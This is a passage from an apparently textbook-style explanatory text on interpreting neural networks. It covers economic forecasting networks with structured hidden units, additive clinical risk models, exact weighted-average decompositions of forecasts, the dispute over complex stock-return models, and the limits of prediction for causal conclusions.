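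Training several networks doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. Three networks trained on different resamples of one group of patients all had a negative interaction between l3 and l10, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85, although the formula that generated the patient data contained no such interaction. Averaging the three networks' predictions would not have removed it.

A network's weights don't show what its inputs and outputs stand for. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, four vehicles and six animals. After Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found which four belonged together, but all its interpretations of pairs of categories were wrong, because it relied on the dataset's usual order. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found a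 similar reliance on prior expectations. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks, but when asked what language text networks had been trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although some of the networks had learned from Python code or from Japanese in Latin letters. In both clinical studies, the prompt supplied the names of the inputs and the meaning of the output.

AI models are quickly getting better at calculating answers from a network's weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write code and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers the weights alone determine. Of its 243 failures, 228 were on problems whose answers depended on real data it had not seen. On 15 of the hardest of these data-dependent problems, Astra solved one and its successor,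 GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 14.

Better calculation would not have revealed that deaths were under-recorded. Suppose women farmers over 65 really do survive more often at one hospital, while at another they die as often as other patients but many die at home, unrecorded. If the two hospitals' records are identical, training from the same seed produces identical weights. Astra could show that the network gives these women an unusually low risk, and by how much, but someone would have to follow up the patients to learn whether they had survived.

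## Networks built so that their hidden units stand for known quantities

The previous section described using language models to interpret a network after training. A designer can fix part of a hidden unit's meaning before training by choosing which inputs the unit can depend on. In an ordinary network every hidden unit takes every input, so one unit may mix oil prices with unemployment. If the designer removes all of a unit's incoming connections except those from labour-market data, its output depends only on those data. Such a unit also can't swap places with a unit that has other inputs, which removes one reason why ordinary hidden units have no fixed meaning.

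### The Phillips curve as a last layer

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists now use the name Phillips curve for a family of equations that explain price inflation. In the usual version, inflation depends on the inflation that people expect and on the output gap, which is the difference between demand and what the economy can produce without strain. The gap is positive when the economy overheats and negative when there is slack, meaning idle workers and machines. Many economists add the prices of commodities such as oil:

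inflation = a × expected inflation + b × output gap + c × commodity prices + noise

Nobody observes expected inflation or the output gap directly. Economists commonly estimate the gap by drawing a smooth line through GDP or unemployment to represent its normal level, then measuring the distance from that line. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, instead used a neural network to construct both quantities from data. This Hemisphere Neural Network is also the specially structured network used for the inflation forecasts in *LGB+*.

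The network uses quarterly American series and divides them into groups. Each group feeds a network of its own, called a hemisphere, which has several hidden layers and ends in a single unit:

| Unit | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | The date |
| Short-run expectations | Surveys of forecasters and households, past inflation, price indexes |
| Output gap | Employment, hours, vacancies, industrial production, GDP and its parts |
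| Commodity prices | Oil, gas and metal prices |

The last layer only adds the four units up:

forecast = long-run expectations + short-run expectations + output gap + commodity prices

Each term is in percentage points of inflation and already includes its coefficient. If the units equal 2.5, 0.3, 1.4 and −0.2, the forecast is the sum, 4.0%, and 1.4 points of it come from the data on economic activity.

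The weights inside a hemisphere are no easier to interpret than any other weights. There are more than two million of them, trained on fewer than 240 quarters of data. To keep noise out of the four units, Goulet Coulombe trained 300 networks on different selections of the quarters and calculated the units' values for each quarter using only networks that had not trained on it.

### What the separation assumes

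Goulet Coulombe calls the main assumption separability, meaning that the activity data add the same amount to the forecast whatever people expect inflation to be. If a shortage of workers raises prices more when households already expect high inflation, this network cannot represent that. Likewise, if the marker network's two markers belonged to separate hemispheres, no unit could take their sum, and the network could not represent the extra risk from having both. Inputs within the same hemisphere can still interact.

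One way to judge the assumption is to see whether forecasts improve without it. Goulet Coulombe compared the restricted networks with a fully connected one on the same inputs, along with simpler models, for forecasts from 2008 to 2021. Excluding 2020, the restricted networks' typical errors were 10% to 25% smaller than those of an autoregression on four past values. The models closest to them in accuracy were a ten-year average of inflation, a Phillips curve regression that included survey expectations, and sometimes a random forest. The fully connected network did worse. With this little data, the restriction seems to have helped the forecasts more by keeping out noise than it hurt them by ruling out interactions, though those interactions could still exist.

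Leaving out 2020 makes these networks look more accurate, because they forecast far too little inflation after the economy shut down that spring. Goulet Coulombe argues in their defence that another version, with an extra hemisphere for uncertainty and trained only on data up to 2019, gave its forecasts for the second half of 2020 a huge margin of error. A forecaster using that version would have known to ignore those forecasts.

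### Only the product of the gap and its coefficient

The third unit in the table outputs b × output gap, not the gap itself. A contribution of 1.4 points could come from a gap of 2.8 and a coefficient of 0.5, or from a gap of 1 and a coefficient of 1.4. If both can change over time, the same ambiguity arises every quarter, and no amount of inflation data would resolve it. The problem resembles the rescaling of ReLU units.

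To split the product, Goulet Coulombe built a second version with one more assumption. The coefficient depends only on the date, and the gap depends only on the activity data:

contribution of activity = b(date) × gap(activity data)

An abrupt change in the contribution must then come from the gap. The two factors are still not uniquely determined, because reversing both signs, or doubling the gap and halving b, leaves the contribution unchanged. The network therefore restricts b to positive values, and Goulet Coulombe gives the gap the same standard deviation as the output gap that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes.

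The zero point of the estimated gap is also arbitrary. Adding 1 to the gap in every quarter raises the forecast by b(date), but the long-run unit is a flexible function of the date and can fall by the same amount, leaving the forecast unchanged. Goulet Coulombe sets the average contribution of activity over the sample to zero, so a contribution of zero describes an average quarter rather than an economy at capacity, which is what an output gap of zero means in a textbook.

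The extra assumption affects the estimates of both the gap and its coefficient. If the true Phillips curve is steeper in a hot economy, doubling a large gap more than doubles its effect. The coefficient can't depend on the gap, so the network has to estimate a larger gap rather than a larger coefficient. Goulet Coulombe writes that what can be said about the two factors "depends perfectly on what we assume they can be". With this split, the coefficient fell sharply in the early 1980s and recovered somewhat from the 2000s, whereas standard regressions put it close to zero in recent decades.

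### The inflation of 2021

American inflation rose in 2021 to its highest rate in decades, and most Phillips curve models failed to predict it. Goulet Coulombe trained the network on data up to the end of 2019, then gave it the new data without changing any weights. From the last quarter of 2020, its inflation forecasts were consistently above 4.5% at an annual rate. Models that measured the gap by unemployment forecast much lower inflation, because unemployment was still high enough to make their gaps negative for most of 2021.

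The difference came from the inputs that the activity hemisphere relies on. Goulet Coulombe used a variant of permutation importance, shuffling each series in turn and measuring how much the unit's value changed. Average weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies mattered most, while GDP and the unemployment rate hardly mattered. Vacancies were at a record high in late 2021.

The split between the units is less certain than the total. In the 2022 draft, the expectations unit jumped suddenly before a very large positive gap appeared. In the abstract of the published version, Goulet Coulombe (2025) attributes the upswing to a large positive gap from late 2020 and does not mention expectations. The estimated gap also depends on the target. In the second quarter of 2021, it was negative when the target was overall consumer prices, but stayed well above zero when the target excluded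 food and energy or was inflation over the following year.

### A trend that 122 indicators move

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, used the same strategy for trend inflation, the slow-moving level that remains when temporary price changes fade. Standard models let random shocks move the trend, so they can't explain why it rose. Montes-Galdón, an economist at the European Central Bank, replaced the shocks with the output of a network:

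this month's trend = 0.995 × last month's trend + 0.005 × network output

If the trend is 2% and the network's output is 42%, the trend rises by only 0.2 percentage points, to 2.2%. The output has to stay high for many months to move the trend far. A second equation predicts inflation from its past twelve values and the trend, and is built so that inflation tends to return to the trend.

The word "trend" fits here mainly because of the number 0.995, which Montes-Galdón chose rather than estimated. With a much smaller number, the same network could produce a "trend" that followed ordinary monthly ups and downs.

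The network's inputs are 122 monthly US indicators from February 1970 to December 2025. Montes-Galdón trained it to estimate either a current trend, which best fits inflation in the same month, or a forward-looking trend, which best predicts inflation over the next twelve months. One design uses only the current month's indicators, and the other replaces each indicator with a weighted average of its current and past values, giving more weight to months that are recent or had similar conditions.

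The indicators form nine groups, and Shapley values divide each movement of the trend among them. The current trend rose by a little over five percentage points in both designs from January 2019 to its peak after the pandemic. The employment group, which includes jobs, hours, unemployment and vacancies, accounts for 41% of the rise in the first design and 52% in the second. This is consistent with Goulet Coulombe's finding about hours and vacancies.

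For the forward-looking trend, however, the designs disagree. The table shows the points that each group contributed from January 2019 to the peak in March 2021. (The total includes a small remainder.)

| Group | Current month only | Average over past months |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
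| All others | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| Total | 4.91 | 5.56 |

An economist would blame the recovery and the labour market if using the first design, or the surge of money and credit in 2020 if using the second. That surge lasted only a few months, but the second design averages money and credit data over past months, so the surge stays in its inputs for longer. When Montes-Galdón recalculated the second design's trend using only the current month's money and credit data, their contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points. Neither design's forecasts from the post-pandemic years were significantly more accurate than the other's, so they can't be used to choose between the two. Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as uncertainty about the model.

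Agreement between the designs would not establish the causes either. Montes-Galdón warns that "the groups of indicators are not structural shocks", meaning they don't correspond to separate causes. Employment can rise because companies want more workers or because more people look for work, and the two tend to push wages in opposite directions. The prices group includes hourly earnings, so it also covers part of the labour market.

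### The trend as a forecaster

Montes-Galdón also retrained the networks every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only the data up to that month, and compared their forecasts with a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. In the first survey of 2021, the professionals expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year. The networks forecast 3.8% with one design of the forward-looking trend and 3.9% with the other. Inflation turned out to be 7.3%, so the networks' errors were about two thirds as large as the professionals'.

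Once inflation started falling, the professionals did much better. Over the six surveys from mid-2022 to the end of 2023 their typical error was 0.5 points, against 2.1 to 2.3 for the networks. For the whole episode the figures were 3.1 for the professionals and about 2.2 for the networks, but a plain autoregression on twelve past values of inflation had an error of 2.1. The networks also had the benefit of economic data as revised up to September 2026, which no forecaster had in 2021. So the reason to prefer this model to an autoregression is mostly the explanation that comes with the forecast. (Its estimates of the range of possible outcomes were slightly better, though mostly not by a significant margin.)

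That explanation changed a great deal when the networks were retrained on later data. Trained on data up to June 2022, the two designs estimated that the forward-looking trend had risen by 8.6 and 8.9 points since January 2019, with employment contributing 5.6 and 5.0 points. Trained on the full data up to 2025, they estimated rises of 1.3 and 1.9 points over the same months, with employment contributing 1.7 and −0.3 points. Inflation fell after June 2022 although the labour market remained tight, and retraining reduced the weight on employment, which changed the estimates for past months as well as the forecasts.

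### Clinical networks with one curve per input

A neural additive model takes the separation of inputs as far as it can go, by giving every input its own small network. The log-odds of the outcome are the sum of the results:

log-odds = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

In *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a model to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. Its nine inputs include the ages of the donor and the recipient, how long the donor heart went without a blood supply, and whether the recipient was on a ventilator. On American patients, it had an AUC of 0.827, compared with 0.773 for an earlier neural network and 0.643 for IMPACT, a standard risk score. On two European registries, with 3,061 and 1,546 patients, its AUCs were 0.789 and 0.776, respectively.

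The European figures are safer to rely on than the American ones. Zhou and colleagues started with 144,979 American records, of which 81,327 were eligible, and set aside the most recent 15,200 for validation. But in one place they describe the validation group as all 144,979, which would include the patients they trained on. A fourth test, with an AUC of 0.821, had only 14 patients, too few to support any conclusion.

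This design gives doctors nine curves, each showing how one input changes the log-odds, drawn above a chart of how many patients had each value. The curves and a constant make up the entire model. A transplant surgeon can check whether risk rises with the time the heart spent without blood, or whether an odd dip in the age curve falls where there were hardly any patients. Unlike SHAP, the curves involve no approximation, and reading them doesn't require choosing a baseline.

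Five of the nine inputs have only the values yes and no, so their curves consist of two points, which an ordinary logistic regression coefficient could represent equally well. The network can therefore differ from a logistic regression only in the curves for the other four inputs. Like a regression without product terms, it has no interactions, so it can't show whether hearts from older donors tolerate a long journey worse than hearts from younger ones. The units are named accurately, since the unit for donor age depends only on donor age. Interpreting its curve as the effect of donor age still raises all the problems of interpreting a regression coefficient as an effect.

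The same approach works when each input is a signal recorded over time. *Neonatal apnea and hypopnea prediction in infants with Robin sequence* describes a model that predicts pauses and reductions in breathing in babies with a condition that narrows the airway. The model adds up the contributions of separate networks, so a doctor can see how much each type of signal added to a warning. Its average AUC was 0.80.

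Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, give up the single curves to allow combinations of measurements. Their network, MEDIC, first sorts each measurement into ranges, such as low, normal and high, and learns the boundaries during training. It then selects small sets of ranges to use together, for example raised blood sugar with a high body mass index. Finally, it compares the new patient's sets with stored examples, called prototypes, and bases the prediction on how close they are. The last stage of training replaces each prototype with the closest matching part of a real patient's record.

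A doctor can check whether the boundaries agree with accepted clinical ranges, whether the combinations make medical sense, and which earlier cases support a diagnosis. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe MEDIC's accuracy as competitive with common methods on standard medical datasets. But one step remains hidden, because the network measures closeness after passing each set of ranges through an ordinary hidden layer. Two sets that it treats as similar may therefore not look similar to a doctor.

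### Does the "output gap" unit measure the output gap?

A unit that stands for donor age can be checked against the patient's file, but no record contains the true output gap. Supporters of the Hemisphere Neural Network can reply that the usual measures have the same weakness. Treating a smooth line through unemployment as its normal rate is also an assumption, and estimates of the gap often change a lot when later data arrive. Economists also disagree about what normal unemployment is. Hall and Kudlyak (2025), in *The Active Role of the Natural Rate of Unemployment*, propose that the normal rate may itself move with the business cycle, and show that treating it as nearly constant would explain why the Phillips curve looks so flat. If they are right, a unit that disagrees with the CBO's gap may be the better measure.

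The unit also passed some tests. Its path up to the pandemic looked similar when Goulet Coulombe ended the training data at different dates from 2000 onwards. Adding the CBO's gap and an unemployment-based measure to the inputs barely changed it. It followed broadly the same pattern with three different measures of inflation as the target. In a 2022 policy brief, Goulet Coulombe points out that an unemployment-based gap began to agree with the network's only in early 2022, about a year late.

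One argument against the name is that training adjusts the unit to predict inflation, so it picks up anything in the activity data that helps, whether or not it has to do with capacity. For example, weekly hours might lengthen because colleagues are off sick, and vacancies might rise because people are quitting. The design also partly explains one of the main findings, that activity contributes more to inflation than traditional regressions suggest. A summary of the data chosen to predict inflation will usually be more closely related to it than one chosen without using inflation data.

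An experiment in the 2022 draft supports this objection. Goulet Coulombe kept the activity data but changed the target from inflation to the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the American central bank controls. The new activity unit looked much more like a conventional output gap. After 2008, for instance, it recovered slowly, whereas the original had recovered quickly. An economy has only one output gap at a time, so at least one of the two units must be measuring something else. Goulet Coulombe suggests that the central bank's view of slack may differ from the one that fits the inflation record. A simpler explanation is that each unit summarises the activity data to predict its own target.

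The results also depend on how the series are grouped. When unemployment was the only activity series, the activity unit's contribution shrank and was negative throughout the pandemic. When Goulet Coulombe added a hemisphere for all the series not in the other groups, the activity and expectations units both became weaker, especially in the 1970s, because the extra hemisphere now predicted part of what they had predicted before.

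Goulet Coulombe claims no more than this evidence allows. A footnote explains that the paper uses "output gap" loosely, for "a generic latent indicator of economic non-slack". More exactly, the unit measures the part of the inflation forecast that depends on activity data, although its zero point is arbitrary. *Inflation Unpacked* (Allon-Pineda, 2026) applies the network to the Philippines and uses the unit in this more modest way, as one additional measure of inflationary pressure.

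Allon-Pineda could test the expectations unit more directly, because researchers can ask people what inflation they expect. The unit's output agreed with the expectations of businesses and professional forecasters. Such agreement would be weaker evidence in the American network, because its expectations unit takes surveys of expectations as inputs.

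## Forecasts as weighted averages of past outcomes

The Hemisphere Neural Network divides an inflation forecast into contributions from four units. A forecast can also be divided into contributions from past outcomes, such as those of March 1974 and October 2008. For many models this division is exact. An economist can then make a familiar kind of judgment, whether those months resemble the present one, without interpreting any single weight or hidden unit.

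### From output weights to weights on months

We consider a network whose hidden layer has fixed random weights and whose output layer is a linear regression without a constant. Each month has one value per hidden unit. We define the similarity of two months as the sum, over all units, of the products of their values, and we assume the values are scaled so that every month has a similarity of 1 to itself.

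With more hidden units than past months, infinitely many sets of output weights reproduce the past returns exactly. As in the double descent example, the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. That set must be a combination of the past months' lists:

v_k = a_1·h_k(month 1) + … + a_T·h_k(month T)

This is because any other exact solution includes a part that does not affect the fit in any past month. Dropping that part lowers the sum of squares without changing the fit.

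The forecast multiplies each v_k by today's value of unit k and adds up the results. Collecting the terms by month gives a_1 times the similarity of month 1 to today, plus a_2 times the similarity of month 2 to today, and so on. The numbers a_1 to a_T follow from the requirement of an exact fit in each of the T past months. Let S be the table of similarities among the past months, s the list of their similarities to today, and r the list of past returns. Then a = S⁻¹r, and:

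forecast = w_1·r_1 + … + w_T·r_T, where w = S⁻¹s

Suppose that there are two past months, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other and of 0.9 and 0.6 to today. The weights solve two equations:

w_1 + 0.5·w_2 = 0.9

0.5·w_1 + w_2 = 0.6

The solution gives the two months weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the returns that followed them were 2% and −1%, the forecast is 0.8 × 2% − 0.2 × 1% = 1.4%. The second month has a weight of only 0.2, despite its similarity of 0.6, because most of that similarity comes from its resemblance to the first month.

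The two equations do not contain the past returns, which enter the forecast only when the weights multiply them. The equations also leave out the number of hidden units, so 12,000 units affect the forecast only through the similarities they produce.

The term "weighted average" is slightly loose, because the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. With similarities to today of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 1 and −0.2, and the forecast of 2.2% is higher than either past return. With similarities of 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.07 each and the forecast is 0.07%, so a month unlike any in the data gets a forecast near zero.

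Adding a constant to the regression makes the weights always add up to 1, which matters a great deal for stock returns. The month with similarities of 0.1 and 0.1 now gets weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so its forecast is the plain average of the past returns, 0.5%. The forecast of 1.4% stays the same because its weights already added up to 1.

### Exact and approximate versions

The formula is exact for least squares and for regressions with a penalty on squared coefficients, whether they use the original inputs or random features. The penalty adds a positive number to each month's similarity to itself. If that number is 0.5 in the example, the weights on past outcomes fall to 0.53 and 0.23, and the forecast falls to 0.83%.

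In a network with learned hidden weights, the similarities also depend on the past outcomes. If one past return had been 3% instead of 2%, training would have produced different hidden units and therefore a different weight on every month.

A weaker result survives. Suppose that the loss includes a penalty on squared output weights and that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Each output weight is then proportional to the sum, over past cases, of the case's error times the unit's value. For a network that predicts death, this gives:

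log-odds = constant + c × [(y_1 − p_1)·s_1 + … + (y_n − p_n)·s_n]

Here y_i is 1 if patient i died, p_i is that patient's predicted risk, s_i is the patient's similarity to the new patient, and c depends on the strength of the penalty. A past patient who died despite a predicted risk of 10% raises the log-odds nine times as much as an equally similar one who died with a predicted risk of 90%. Early stopping and dropout make the formula approximate, because training then does not end at a minimum of the penalized loss.

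A whole network's forecasts can also be approximated as weighted averages of past outcomes. According to Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, very wide networks behave almost like a regression on fixed features, and several papers since 2020 have found that a similarity-based regression closely reproduces the predictions of trained networks in general. In this regression, two cases are similar if small changes in the network's weights move both predictions in the same way. The regression can show which cases a trained network draws on, but the similarities may themselves reflect the outcomes, so the two are no longer cleanly separated as they were in the two-month example.

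### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

The best-known use of the exact formula was in a dispute about forecasting the American stock market. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued that models with few parameters severely understate how predictable the market is. Using monthly returns from 1926 to 2020, they took as inputs the previous month's return and 14 standard predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and inflation. A random hidden layer turned these into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum. They trained the output layer on only the latest 12 months, forecast the next month, and then moved the training window forward a month. The model therefore had up to 1,000 output weights per observation.

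The investment was proportional to the forecast, so a forecast of 1% meant holding twice as much of the index as a forecast of 0.5%. In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the largest models, compared with about 0.5 for simply holding the index. The case for the strategy is that its timing earned a return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain, with a t-statistic of 2.9.

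The Sharpe ratio also rose with the number of features, as the theory in the paper predicts. More features can approximate the unknown relation between inputs and returns more closely, and choosing the smallest output weights keeps the forecasts stable. Kelly advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

Using only 12 months of data was surprising because the dividend-price ratio barely changes within a year, and economists normally assume that learning its relation to returns takes decades of data. *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025.

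### A momentum rule in disguise

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out the weights that the 12,000 features place on the 12 past returns. With so many random sines and cosines, the similarity of two months is almost exactly:

similarity = exp(−2·d²)

Here d is the distance between the two months' inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the 15 squared differences. Two months at a distance of 0.23 have a similarity of 0.9, and at a distance of 0.5 it is 0.6. The features are therefore a roundabout way to calculate a formula that needs only the 15 inputs. (Malamud and colleagues also rescaled each feature within every 12-month window, which required a correction. With it, the formula's forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the features.)

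Most of the inputs change slowly, so the most recent month is nearly always the one most similar to the present. The latest return therefore tends to get the largest weight, and the weights decline for earlier months. Trading on such forecasts tends to mean buying more after recent gains, which is known as a momentum strategy.

In a turbulent year, the inputs change more from month to month, so the similarities between months shrink. If all the distances in the two-month example were three times as large, the similarities to today would fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.39 and 0.01. The weights would also be 0.39 and 0.01, and the forecast would drop from 1.4% to 0.77%. Because the regression has no constant, smaller weights lead to a smaller forecast and a smaller investment.

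Nagel then wrote this behaviour down as a rule that needs no regression at all. With r_1 as last month's return and r_12 as the return a year ago:

forecast = 0.05 × (12·r_1 + 11·r_2 + … + 1·r_12) / 78 / (average variance of the inputs)

The table compares the strategies by their information ratio, which is the average annual return not explained by market exposure, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return.

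| Strategy | Actual data | Artificial returns that reverse | Inputs with scrambled signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random features | 0.255 | −0.193 | 0.228 |
| Similarity formula | 0.306 | −0.185 | 0.278 |
| Simple rule | 0.388 | −0.432 | 0.388 |

On the actual data, the simple rule did better than the features it imitates. When Nagel also subtracted the part of the features' return that the rule explains, the unexplained return fell by about two thirds, and the rest was not statistically significant. Almost all the gains of the three strategies came before the 1970s.

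To create the artificial returns, Nagel added a simulated series to the real returns so that gains tended to precede losses. A method that learned from the returns should have stopped buying after gains. The features still produced the same kind of momentum weights and lost money relative to their market exposure.

To scramble the inputs, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each input's monthly surprises but kept its slow drift and its calm and turbulent periods. This destroys most of the information the inputs could contain about future returns, yet the information ratio hardly fell. The scrambling experiment is more convincing than the one with reversing returns, because the loss there had a t-statistic of only −1.8.

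The derivation above explains both results. The weights depend only on the inputs, so past returns don't affect which months the model weights most heavily. With decades of data this would not be a problem, because the months most similar to today would come from many different periods, and the average of the returns that followed them would be informative. With only 12 months of data, the model can only average returns from the last 12 months.

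### The historical average

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) adds the constant that Malamud and colleagues left out. They had divided each return by its recent volatility, and the scaled returns averaged 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5, so leaving out the constant was harmful.

With the constant, the 12,000 features had an out-of-sample R² of −1%, even when the benchmark was the average return over the last 12 months, which is easy to beat. Between 1931 and 2020, the features gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for investing in proportion to the 12-month average and 0.51 for holding the index. After 1975, the ratios were 0.34, 0.35 and 0.56, respectively.

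The paper also proves that if no feature has any predictive value, the best penalty on the output weights is infinitely large, which turns the forecast into the plain average. Choosing the penalty on validation data led to the largest available value in 48% of months. A further test replaced the features with those from randomly chosen periods of history. The Sharpe ratio from the real features was only at the 33rd percentile of the ratios from the random periods. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found that more complex models did not outperform a standard penalised regression.

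The historical average explains the version with a constant better than it explains the original, which has none. The strategy's returns have a correlation of 0.86 with those of the 12-month-average strategy when the constant is included, but only 0.38 when it isn't. In the original, the part of the return that neither the market nor the average explains has a t-statistic of 1.88, just below the usual threshold. As the two-month example shows, when the present resembles no past month, a regression with a constant forecasts the average, while one without forecasts zero. Nagel's rule, which cuts the investment in turbulent years, is therefore the better description of the strategy Malamud and colleagues built.

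### The defence of complexity

Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have "little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings". 양 (2025) lists their answers one by one in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides from Seoul National University.

They left out the constant to stop the regression from simply following the momentum effect. They say that models with a constant correlate strongly with momentum, which fits the figure of 0.86. They also call Nagel's rule a distillation of the complex model, meaning that nobody would have thought of the rule without first seeing the model's forecasts. They add that changing the returns but not the inputs removes any link between the two, so a failure on the artificial returns is to be expected.

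The objection about the artificial returns has some merit, but it doesn't explain why the method kept buying after gains, and it doesn't apply to the scrambled inputs. Kelly and Malamud had run their own test with fake inputs that drifted as slowly as the real ones, and the predictive power vanished. Nagel points out that their fake inputs had constant volatility, so they lacked the calm and turbulent periods on which the size of the investment depends.

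Researchers also disagree about how to count complexity. Buncic found that the advantage of large models disappears if an analyst averages the forecasts from many random draws of features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is in effect a large model, and they now recommend such ensembles. Their answer is reasonable, because the number of parameters in a single regression is a poor measure of how flexible the final forecast is.

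Anyone who calls the rule a distillation agrees that it largely reproduces the forecast. The remaining question is whether the strategy learned the rule, and it is hard to see how it could have done so from 12 returns that have no influence on the weights the forecast gives them. This conclusion is narrow. Nagel accepts that a large, well-regularised model will often beat a small one that omits relevant inputs, and the evidence on thousands of individual stocks comes from far more data.

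### Limits to learning

Nagel also calculated the Sharpe ratio the strategy could have achieved if its premise were true. He assumed that returns depend on 12,000 features and that the analyst knows all of them but has only 12 months of data. With a realistic amount of noise, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.017 a year. With no noise, it would be about 0.10, still far below the roughly 0.3 in the original results. Twelve observations can determine the output weights in only 12 of 12,000 directions, so on average the estimate recovers a thousandth of the squared size of the true weights.

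The calculation treats the features as unrelated, although they all come from the same 15 inputs, so its figures are approximate. The limit of 12 directions holds even without that assumption. Switching from monthly to daily data would barely help, because a slowly moving ratio has nearly the same value on neighbouring days.

Chen and colleagues start from the same limit but are more optimistic about predictability. Each past return contains noise, which the weights carry into the forecast. If the noise is independent across months and has variance σ² in each month, the noise in the forecast has variance σ² × (w_1² + … + w_T²). In the two-month example, the sum of squared weights is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Chen and colleagues average this sum over the test months and call the result the limits-to-learning gap, L. Computing L requires only the inputs.

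If returns were pure noise, a model with L = 0.68 would have an out-of-sample R² of −68% against a forecast of zero. A model that does less badly than this must have picked up something real. In general, for large samples:

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

A measured R² of −50% with L = 0.68 therefore implies that someone who knew the true relation could explain at least 0.18/1.68, or 11%, of the variance. For the American market, Chen and colleagues obtain a bound of at least 20%, although their models' measured R² was negative. Campbell and Thompson's warning about forecasts that are too profitable to believe doesn't rule this out, because investors can't trade on a relation that nobody has enough data to learn. One encouraging check is that, for unexpected changes in the Treasury bill rate, the bound was 10% and the best nonlinear model reached an R² of 10%.

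However, the proof requires the noise to have the same variance every month and to be independent of all the inputs, including later ones. Market returns meet neither condition. Turbulent months cluster together, and a surprise fall in share prices raises the next dividend-price ratio. If a model puts its largest weights on calm years, as the 12-month models do, it picks up less noise than the formula assumes, so the formula overstates predictability. The 20% could therefore be too high even as a lower bound.

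So a failed forecast doesn't prove that returns are unpredictable, and a strategy can succeed without its model having learned to predict them. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* similarly cautions against treating its own result as evidence that expected returns are constant.

### Past quarters behind a macroeconomic forecast

Reading a forecast as a weighted average of past outcomes can also help a forecaster with decades of data see which episodes the forecast relies on. Goulet Coulombe does this for quarterly US forecasts in the LGB+ paper. The model's small trees and linear terms weight past outcomes differently.

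Suppose a forecast starts as the average outcome of eight past quarters. A small tree groups the present quarter with two of them, and the forecast moves halfway towards the average outcome of those two. These two quarters then have a weight of 0.31 each, and the other six have 0.06 each.

Suppose that a straight-line term uses one input, which was −1, 0 and 1 in three past quarters and is 1 today. Fitting a line to the three outcomes gives them weights of −0.17, 0.33 and 0.83 in today's forecast. The quarter with an input of −1 has a negative weight, so stronger growth in that quarter lowers the forecast, and a boom can lower it enough to predict a recession.

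Adding up the steps gives each past quarter a total weight, which can be split into a linear part and a tree part. The weights are exact given the selected trees and linear terms, but training used the outcomes to select them, just as it uses outcomes to learn a network's hidden units. Goulet Coulombe derived this split for a version that alternates trees and linear terms on a fixed schedule, but has not yet implemented it for the version that picks the better of the two at each step.

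Such weights would help explain forecasts like those made after interest rates rose in 2022. For several measures of the real economy, the linear terms signalled a recession that never came, partly because production of nondurable materials was falling. Housing starts did slow, and both the linear and tree terms helped to predict it. An importance measure can identify the production series as a source of the pessimistic forecasts, while the observation weights can identify the earlier quarters that led the model to treat falling production as a sign of recession. If most of the weight fell on the recession of 1973 to 1975, for example, a forecaster could ask whether an economy hit by an oil embargo was a good guide to 2023, and adjust the forecast if it was not.

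## What a correct prediction leaves unsaid about causes

A forecaster who can list the past quarters a recession forecast is based on still doesn't know what caused the recessions. The same problem affects medical decisions about individual patients, because a network can correctly predict which patients will die and still be a dangerous guide to whom a hospital should treat.

### One set of records, several possible causes

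The loss depends only on the recorded inputs and outcomes, so training rewards any association between them, wherever it comes from. If the association also holds in the test records, it improves the measured accuracy too. Records of pneumonia patients contain at least four kinds of association:

| Origin of the association | Example | Effect of changing the input |
|---|---|---|
| The input affects the outcome | Cancer drugs that weaken the immune system make pneumonia deadlier | Changes the risk |
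| A third factor affects both | Frail people more often live in nursing homes and more often die | Little or none |
| The input leads to a treatment | Doctors send patients with asthma to intensive care | Depends on whether the treatment changes too |
| The input reflects record-keeping | Doctors skip a blood test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result goes with survival | None |

If two different causal processes produce identical records, training returns the same network for both, as with the two hospitals' records of women farmers. But an intervention could save lives under one process and cause deaths under the other, so we can't infer its effect from the network's accuracy.

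Testing the model at other hospitals would reveal some of these associations. But if every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, the association between asthma and survival will hold at all of them, and testing there won't reveal it.

### The pneumonia studies

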